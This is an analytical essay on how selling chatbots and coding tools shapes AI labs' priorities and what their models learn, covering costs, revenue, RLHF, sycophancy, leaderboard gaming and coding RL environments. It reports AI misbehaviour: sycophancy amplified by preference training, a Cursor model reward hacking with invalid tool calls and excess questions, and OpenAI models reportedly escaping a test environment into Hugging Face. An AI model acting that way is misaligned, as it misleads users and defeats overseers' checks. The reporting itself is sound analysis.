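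In March 2026 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told employees to pause all "side quests" and focus on coding and business users, an order that mainly favoured revenue. About a week later OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app. It also dropped plans to handle purchases inside ChatGPT, but continued to test advertisements there. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* describes the abandoned consumer products as unprofitable, computationally demanding and legally risky for a company that might soon sell shares to the public.

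OpenAI moved computing power from Sora to Codex the same month, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026). This helped both revenue and research, because Codex has paying customers and OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents. The value of the researchers' use, at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. But a company that cared only about research might have given the computing power to pretraining.

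Brockman had taken over products on an interim basis in April. He then took the role permanently and merged the teams for ChatGPT, Codex and the service for outside developers. Sottiaux, who had built Codex, took charge of the core product for consumers, companies and developers. Nick Turley, who had overseen ChatGPT's growth, moved to products for businesses. The merger could serve both goals, because it put more people to work on one general agent. But OpenAI had also halted OpenAI for Science, its programme for speeding up scientific research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman*. This is the clearest case of a research project losing out. OpenAI also gave up possible revenue when it shelved an adult version of ChatGPT after objections from staff, advisers and investors.

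OpenAI made one decision that summer for safety rather than for revenue or faster research. In late July, its unreleased models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI froze or slowed some research and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it worked on safeguards.

In August 2026 Altman told TIME that OpenAI had made missteps in product direction, and that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be". eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) reports the remark alongside Anthropic's lead in coding tools and revenue.

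Altman named two failings without saying that either caused the other. Products may have taken chips from pretraining, which would be consistent with the fall in research's share of OpenAI's computing in 2025, but a shortage of research chips is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI's research computing grew in absolute terms, and the company probably had more of it than Anthropic did. OpenAI spent about twice as much as Anthropic on research computing in 2025. Its lead in chip capacity was smaller, perhaps a fifth at the end of the year if each company's yearly split between research and other uses still applied.

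OpenAI may have spent too much of its research budget on things other than pretraining, or it may have had worse ideas. Trying to do too much could have caused both problems. Lightcap described the OpenAI of 2025 as "doing a bazillion things". The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI's priorities were clearly more commercial than a year before, but not purely commercial. It stopped the science programme, but it also closed a video app with many users and kept its work on an automated researcher and on robots. An ordinary product business that ran short of chips would have closed the projects without customers first.

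### Why serving customers favours small models

Every answer costs money, so a company with a very popular assistant has a strong reason to make its models small. Producing or reading a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each weight the model uses. If a question and its answer total 2,500 tokens, a model that uses 20 billion weights per token needs about 100 trillion operations, while one that uses 400 billion needs about 2,000 trillion.

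An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory perform about 2,000 trillion simple operations per second, and in 2024 it rented for roughly $2 an hour. If it reaches a tenth of that speed in practice, the costs are as follows.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 20 billion | 400 billion |
| Operations per query | 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion |
| Chip time per query | 0.5 seconds | 10 seconds |
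| Cost per query | 0.03 cents | 0.56 cents |
| Cost of a billion queries a day for a year | $100 million | $2 billion |

The model sizes and the practical speed are assumptions, and real costs also depend on how many requests a chip handles at once and how long each conversation gets. The important figure is the ratio of 20 to 1. Small models are usually faster too, because the chip fetches fewer weights from memory for each new token.

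A company can keep both models and put a router in front of them, a program that chooses a model for each request. Converting kilograms to pounds doesn't need the large model, but a subtle legal question might. If the router sends 80% of queries to the small model, the average cost falls to about 0.13 cents, roughly three quarters less than using the large model for everything. But the router may send a hard question to the small model, and the user then gets a poor answer without knowing that a better model was available. Someone who tries only a free chatbot may therefore underestimate what the company's best model can do.

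Serving costs also affect what a company trains. Suppose it could spend an extra $200 million on training to make the small model as good as the large one at ordinary requests. At a billion queries a day, it would recover the money in about 38 days. A laboratory without customers would have less reason to do this, and might spend the $200 million on a larger model instead. It would still benefit somewhat from models that are cheap to run, because reinforcement learning requires a model to make a huge number of attempts.

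Coding agents can make a more expensive model worthwhile. A long programming job might use a thousand times as many tokens as a chat query, which comes to about 28 cents with the small model and $5.56 with the large one. If an hour of a programmer's time costs $100, the large model is worth the extra $5.28 if it saves a little over three minutes. Anthropic's sales are consistent with this. In July 2026 it took in more money than any competitor even though its tokens cost more and it sold fewer of them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'*. So commercial demand favors cheap models for free chat but can favor more capable ones for paid work.

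Running AI models has also become more efficient. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same raw computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

This has helped make serving customers very profitable. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says OpenAI once lost money on every sale of GPT-4, even before counting training costs. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel says that by August 2026 a megawatt of computing capacity cost about $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had reached as much as $50 million. On those figures, a megawatt that serves customers can pay for itself and at least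 two more megawatts for research, before salaries and other costs. This supports the idea that products pay for research and helps explain how Anthropic could use a smaller share of its chips to serve customers while selling more to them.

### Revenue

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.5 billion in 2025. By August 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with annualised revenue above $65 billion against roughly $40 billion, according to TIME figures cited by eWeek. Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it's much higher than revenue over the previous twelve months.

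OpenAI's income comes from subscriptions, business contracts and developers who pay to use its models in their own software. Its revenue from businesses passed its revenue from consumers for the first time in July 2026. Anthropic depends more on coding and other business use.

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its 20% share of comparable sales through Microsoft as revenue, and since April 2026 it has received no share of them.

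Epoch AI estimates that such sales made up 20–25% of Anthropic's revenue from running models in 2025. If the share was the same in August 2026, Anthropic's figure without those sales would be about $50 billion, still higher than OpenAI's at the time.

Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's filing lists about $800 billion in chip contracts, roughly twelve times its annualised revenue in August, and OpenAI reportedly plans about $750 billion of computing through 2030. Neither could therefore put research ahead of its customers unless investors were willing to pay the difference.

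## How does selling a chatbot change what a model learns?

Companies that sell assistants want subscribers to come back, and they can see which answers people like. ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI sometimes shows them two answers and asks which is better. It uses some of this feedback in preference training, so users influence what the next version of the model learns.

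The company collects ratings and comparisons, fits a reward model to them, trains the assistant to earn high rewards, and releases it. People then use the new version, and their ratings go into the next round.

### From votes to rewards

A reward model reads a request and an answer and gives the answer a number, its reward. It is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a number instead of text. Raters don't supply these numbers. They only choose between two answers, and developers adjust the reward model until its numbers explain the choices as well as possible. The usual link between numbers and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

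P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap between the rewards from raters' choices. If raters choose one answer over another 60% of the time, the gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

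Next, the assistant writes several answers to each of many requests, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the assistant drifts from the model it started as.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several rewards, including ones for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each reward affects how the finished model behaves.

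Traditionally, the raters are paid annotators who follow written guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, points out that these annotators may not want what ordinary users want. A company with a popular assistant can also use its customers as raters, and they are a far larger group. Customers know what they wanted from a conversation, which an annotator can only guess, but they often can't tell whether the answer is true.

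### How a slight liking for agreement grows

Many people prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when the user is wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training, commonly called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes sycophancy worse.

In an idealised version of the training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the company trains for reward. Sycophancy increases if e^(βr) is larger on average for answers that agree with the user's mistake than for answers that correct it.

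For example, suppose a model initially agrees with a certain mistake 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons. If all agreeing answers get one reward and all correcting answers get another, the reward gap is 0.41 and training has the following effect.

| Training pressure (β) | Share of answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
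| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Raters who favour agreement only 60% of the time can therefore produce a model that agrees almost every time. The effect is much weaker when the model is already very likely to state the facts correctly. If it starts out agreeing only 0.1% of the time, a β of 5 raises that to just under 1%. Earlier studies that Shapira and colleagues cite found that sycophancy tends to rise with model size, even though larger models have more factual knowledge.

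In their experiments, the researchers often found reward gaps in favour of agreement, and these gaps predicted which way the model's behaviour would move. They also derived the smallest change to the reward that stops sycophancy from growing, which is a penalty for agreement. To apply this penalty, a company needs to recognise when the user is wrong, which is hard in a conversation about someone's marriage or business plan.

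### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

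The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more simply that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

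Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions to different users and compares the results. None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured much the same thing that the new reward had encouraged.

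Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), adds details from more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The update, known internally as HH, had won the A/B tests partly because people who got it were more likely to return the next day. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

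Staff who examined HH concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who argues that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophancy and other behavioural faults as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. But the version it restored in April was also too flattering, according to Altman's description of the last few updates. OpenAI kept that version because it had made gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose.

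### Engagement as a target

A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer, but a business also cares whether the person comes back. OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, and Turley, who then worked on its products, told the Times that the tracking was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, how often people returned had become an important measure.

By 2023, Chai, a chatbot app, was using predicted engagement to choose its replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes a dataset of 50 million partial conversations, labelled with signals such as how many more messages the user sent. Chai trained a reward model on these signals to predict engagement. The chatbot then drafted several replies each time and showed the user the one with the highest predicted engagement.

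Meta's experiment is more informative because it varied the strength of the reward. Users of Meta's assistant can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. The first got no reward for predicted hearts, the second got a small one, and the third got a reward three times as large.

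In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the second received 9.7% more hearts than the first, and the third received 28% more. The 28% increase meant roughly 1.3 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further in the third. The answers became more positive and bubbly. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often use a heart to close a friendly chat. The reward model also gave justified refusals lower scores, because few people give a heart to an assistant that has just refused their request.

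Meta chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation may exist because people who already enjoy chatbots give more hearts.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Many users found it cold, and one wrote on Reddit of losing "my only friend overnight". Within days OpenAI offered GPT-4o again, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

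OpenAI (2026) later said that some paying users preferred GPT-4o's warmth or needed more time to move their creative work to a new model, and that their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By January 2026 only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, about 100,000 people by Fortune's estimate (2026), and OpenAI retired it in February. That share is a poor measure of how many people had wanted it back in August, because the newer models had become warmer by January.

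In October, two months before Altman's code red, Turley declared a "Code Orange". According to the Times, he told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and the accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company watches whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That may be true for most people, but the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, nine of whom went to hospital and three of whom died.

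In April users complained about too much flattery, and in August about too little warmth. These were probably different people, and a single reward averages their preferences. OpenAI now lets customers choose a tone, such as "Friendly", and adjust the warmth themselves. This reduces the need for one compromise, but someone harmed by constant validation may well ask for more of it.

### Does pleasing people cost ability?

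OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on other user feedback before it added the thumbs reward in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal, which ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that the company used comparisons that ChatGPT showed people millions of times a day. GPT-4o became very popular, but pre-release versions that relied heavily on this feedback improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning.

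In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The researchers tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. Another AI model judges the ArenaHard answers.

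| Share of Arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on prompts like Arena's more than doubled, while the exam score dipped and then mostly recovered. Each row has only one model, so the dip could be chance. It could also have occurred because the copies given more Arena data were trained on fewer examples of mathematics, code and other tasks. The experiment is only indirect evidence about preference training, because the models learned from example answers rather than from a reward model.

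The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more flattering and also better at mathematics, science and coding, so flattery and ability can increase together when an update includes several kinds of training. Meta's drop in helpfulness doesn't show that the assistant knew less or reasoned worse, because the score came from another reward model, which imitated annotators' choices.

On this evidence, training for approval leaves general ability roughly unchanged. It can still make answers worse, because a sycophantic model may endorse an error it would have corrected if asked neutrally. It also uses training effort that could have gone elsewhere, which fits McGrew's experience that an appealing personality takes separate work.

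The same kind of feedback can also affect how often customers get a company's best technology. GPT-5's router learns partly from when users switch models and which responses they prefer, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*. It also learns from measured correctness, which should counteract a preference for answers that merely sound good.

A forecaster should not treat every new release as a step in general ability, because a better conversational manner may matter a great deal to customers while adding almost nothing to what the model can do. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present GPT-5.3 Instant, from 2026, mainly as an improvement in tone, relevance and conversational flow, and add that problems in these areas "don’t always show up in benchmarks".

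### When votes become the test

Chatbot Arena uses people's preferences to evaluate models. It started in 2023 as an academic project, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to models instead of answers and publishes a rating for each one. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 20-point lead means winning about 53%.

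Visitors to a chatbot rating site ask whatever they like, so the site covers needs that a fixed exam would miss. But if a company has trained its model to win people's approval, a high rating mostly confirms that the training worked, and is weak evidence that the model has improved at anything else.

The votes also reflect who visits the site. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee et al., 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. The models' rankings varied by topic. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of these cases, although the replies often hardly differed.

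Singh and colleagues drew on two million votes to examine how companies used the site. Companies could test unreleased models there anonymously and publish only the score they liked best. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Companies also received the prompts people gave their models, and Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the data. These prompts help with later tests because about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site, and they disclosed this.

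### Picking the best of 27

Suppose a company submits 27 equally good variants. Each gets a slightly different rating, because chance affects who votes and what they ask. If these errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. The company can publish that rating and drop the other 26.

How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 10 points, so the best of 27 would gain about 20 points by luck. That raises its predicted chance of winning a vote against an equally good model from 50% to only 53%. But ratings on the site are so close together that four other models ranked between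 the two identical copies.

With three times as many votes, the standard deviation falls to about 6 points and the gain from luck to about 12. The leaderboard's operator, LMArena, gives a similar estimate in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give much larger figures from a simulation, about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. These figures are inconsistent, since more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and its smaller estimate is more convincing on this point.

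Real variants differ in quality. If their true ratings and the measurement errors each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the winner would appear about 28 points above the average. About half of that lead would be real, meaning Arena's voters would continue to prefer the model, and the other half would disappear as new votes came in.

### The Llama 4 case

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model that people could download (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the tested model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

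LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes. The experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025) reports that when LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the released version ranked 15th of 101 models when it was released (Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*).

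Luck in choosing among 27 variants is unlikely to explain the difference, because the two models wrote visibly different answers. Meta had apparently tuned one of them to appeal to the voters. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results were "fudged a little bit" (quoted in Branford and Kraft, *The Benchmark Trap*, 2026).

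### LMArena's reply and the new rules

LMArena rejected much of the criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It said that any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also noted, correctly, that the ratings of the two identical copies lay within each other's margins of error, and that ArenaHard, where Arena data had doubled the win rate, uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The ArenaHard experiment shows that Arena data helps with Arena's kind of prompt, but not how many points it would add to a rating on the site.

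Another dispute was mostly about definitions. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused Singh and colleagues of reporting only 8.8%. The researchers had counted fully open-source models (8.9%) separately from models with downloadable weights (29.7%). The two add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

The operator also defended the practice itself, writing in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if early testing helps companies to "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable for a customer choosing a pleasant assistant, but it makes the rating less useful for judging how close a model is to general intelligence, because the company can raise the rating by changing the length, layout and tone of the model's answers.

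Arena's April 2026 rules, in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, address several of the complaints. If a company has tested a model anonymously, the site marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. A company that wants a score published before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and the site removes the model if the company does not. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

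New votes should remove most of the luck from a published rating, and the identity rule addresses what Meta did with Llama 4. But companies can still test several variants, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests to help improve their models. They can also train the model they release to suit voters' taste.

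## How does selling a coding tool change what a model learns?

A vote on Arena shows only which answer a visitor liked, but a company that trains a coding agent can run the agent's code and see whether it works. Programming therefore suits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the model's attempts. Customers also pay well for coding agents, so companies have a reason to give their models a lot of this training.

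### Why code suits both customers and training

Programmers leave records of the work itself. Reed (2026) points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most jobs the internet has only descriptions, commentary and advice. Plenty of people have written about raising money from investors, for example, but few have published their negotiations. A public code repository contains the finished product, its earlier versions and often the discussion behind each change. A model that learns to predict this text is practising part of a programmer's job.

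Programming is also easy to simulate, because a training computer can give the model the same kinds of files, commands and error messages that it will encounter in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* contrasts this with robotics, where a realistic simulation is much harder to build. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote the paper at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, and they find the user harder to simulate than the computer.

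Customers can run tests too, so they can give a coding agent longer jobs with less supervision.

### Building one training environment

Suppose a user of an open-source calendar program reports that a monthly event set for 31 January vanishes in February. A volunteer fixes the program so that the event falls on the last day of shorter months. An engineer can turn this repair into a training task in five steps.

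1. The engineer copies the repository as it stood just before the fix and deletes the later history, so that the model can't look up the answer.
2. From the user's report, the engineer writes the task text: "Monthly events on the 31st disappear in shorter months. Move them to the last day of the month." Without the second sentence, a model might reasonably move the event to 1 March and fail.
3. The engineer puts the code in a container, a sealed-off space on a computer, with tools for searching files, editing them and running commands.
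4. The engineer adds tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and pass after the repair, such as a check that the event appears on 28 February. Others passed all along and must still pass, so that the repair doesn't break weekly events.
5. The engineer writes a grader that gives a reward of 1 if every hidden test passes and 0 otherwise. The volunteer's fix should earn 1 and the unchanged code 0.

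This is the usual pattern for coding tasks, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter. A company can also use the same package as a benchmark, with the score used to compare models instead of to train one. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel says there is no fundamental difference between the two.

During training, the model searches the files, makes changes, runs the program and eventually marks the job as done. In a talk on the AI Engineer site, a speaker from Cursor says attempts at realistic tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls and hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens.

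### What the model learns from eight attempts

Suppose the model tries the calendar task eight times and passes twice. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The training procedure subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so the two passing attempts get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the six failing ones get 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Some versions first divide these numbers by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58.

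In this simple version, every step of an attempt gets the same number. If a passing attempt included a pointless search through fifty files, training makes that search a little more likely. Over many tasks, these effects should roughly cancel out, because pointless searches also turn up in failing attempts.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every number is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so the task's difficulty matters a great deal. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one pass and one failure, assuming the attempts are independent.

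| Model's success rate on the task | Useful group with 8 attempts | Useful group with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 25% | 90% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least 2–3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks that are impossible at first can become useful after the model has improved on easier ones. A company that trains this way therefore keeps needing harder tasks as its model gets better.

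### The trade in tasks

Many startups now build training environments, and older suppliers of human-labelled data, such as Surge and Mercor, sell them too. AI companies also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Barber and Denain think product companies that work with AI developers, as Shopify does with OpenAI, probably help build environments around their own software.

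| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract for three months | Often six or seven figures |

A customer that wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At the usual prices, that would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if all of it went on tasks rather than copies of software. The sum is still small compared with the cost of computing. Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Barber and Denain report an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that builds coding tasks, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so it isn't worth buying a badly made task to save a few hundred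 dollars.

Mechanize, which has about 35 staff, describes their work on a page for job applicants. One engineer handles each task from the idea to the final checks, which takes about a week. The engineer writes little code by hand and mostly directs coding agents and studies transcripts of failed attempts. Checking and repairing the grader usually takes the most time. Graders combine ordinary tests with a rubric, a list of points for another language model to look for in the finished code. Tests are reliable, but the task text has to spell out every detail they depend on. A model with a rubric can accept a wider range of solutions, but it may grade the same work differently each time.

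A week of an engineer's time normally costs more than $2,000, so Mechanize must sell its tasks for more than the usual price or sell each one to several customers.

Reed describes each of these tasks as a week spent patching a single observed failure, and takes this as a sign that AI companies are building abilities one patch at a time. Mechanize does tell its engineers to look for specific weaknesses in current models, but it says the ideal task has several sources of difficulty. Some of the weaknesses are general, such as settling an ambiguous design question instead of asking the people responsible, or ignoring a project's existing conventions. Training models to avoid these could teach habits that help in any project, though how engineers choose the tasks doesn't show how far such habits carry over.

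### From code to office work

Companies apply the same method to other computer work. In a copy of Airbnb, the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. In a copy of Excel, it turns raw sales data into a table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. A copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

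Builders can also combine several programs in one environment. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* describes an environment with Slack, a web browser and a code editor. Halfway through the task, the model gets a Slack message requesting a change. This is closer to ordinary office work than a task that never changes.

Barber and Denain found growing demand for this kind of office work, while one interviewee thought demand for mathematics might be shrinking. The founder of one environment company said that AI companies concentrate on work that is both valuable and easy to measure. Filing an expense report meets both criteria, while deciding whether a colleague's expenses are reasonable may be worth more to an employer but is harder to grade, so the model is likely to get less practice at it.

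The copies of software used to train models are often poor. One researcher complained that many builders let an AI write buggy imitations of websites, which are useless for training. Spreadsheets are harder to imitate than code repositories, which builders can simply copy.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues more broadly that an automated AI researcher doesn't need to be good at PowerPoint, so companies that train models to make slides apparently expect them to remain bad at learning on the job. But customers will pay for slides now, whatever companies expect models to do in five years. Patel also accepts that teaching a model a common tool once, during training, can be more efficient than having it learn the tool again for every customer. Spending on office tasks is therefore weak evidence of what companies believe about general intelligence, though it is good evidence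 of what they hope to sell.

### How Cursor trains on its customers' work

Cursor trained its first agent model, Composer, on real software problems in large repositories, using the search and editing tools from its own product (Cursor's *Composer*). According to Cursor, the next version used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning, and Composer 2 added more pretraining. A model may still behave differently in real use than in even a good simulation. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell whether it is running in a fake environment.

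Cursor therefore also trains on real use. It releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts the weights. It then runs tests to make sure the new version isn't worse, releases it and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the process several times a day. The test doesn't show how much the improvements add up over months. A kept edit is better evidence of quality than a thumbs-up because the programmer has to work with the code afterwards, but programmers also keep code with faults they haven't noticed.

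Jackson and colleagues found two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward by exploiting a flaw in how the company measures success. In one, Cursor had been discarding attempts in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. A discarded attempt has no effect on training, but a failure counts against the model, as the −0.25 did in the calendar example. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

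In the other case, Composer could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, because part of the reward depended on its edits. It would have kept asking more questions and making fewer edits if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed in real use, because customers who want to finish their work will object. This is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less convincing for the clarifying questions, which Cursor caught by monitoring how often Composer edited code rather than through customer complaints.

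Data from Cursor's coding tool soon went into a more general model as well. SpaceX, which owns the AI business formerly known as xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor (2026) presents Grok 4.6, released that week, as an early result of their joint work. In a post copied on Backlist, Elon Musk says that training for another Grok model included "a lot of Cursor data". Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the editor itself became Grok Build on 30 November.

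### Whose code goes into training

Companies' terms determine which customers' work can affect the next model. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), since 24 April 2026 the company has trained on what users of Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ type, the surrounding code and the suggestions they get, unless they opt out. The policy exempts Copilot Business and Enterprise. GitHub doesn't train on stored private repositories, but it may use the parts Copilot processes while someone is working on them.

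Cursor's terms of 3 September 2026, quoted by the terms tracker ConductAtlas, let it train on a customer's code, prompts and edits unless Privacy Mode is on, in which case Cursor promises not to. Anthropic has announced that it will train on chats and coding sessions unless users opt out, according to a brief item in FeedBagel's *GitHub Updates Copilot Data Usage Policy*.

Because GitHub exempts business customers, it gets more data from individuals than from large companies. Its models therefore have less chance to learn from the messy code inside those companies, which Brockman said OpenAI's models had never seen. GitHub has partly filled this gap with data from Microsoft's employees, and reports that users then accepted more of the model's suggestions in several languages.

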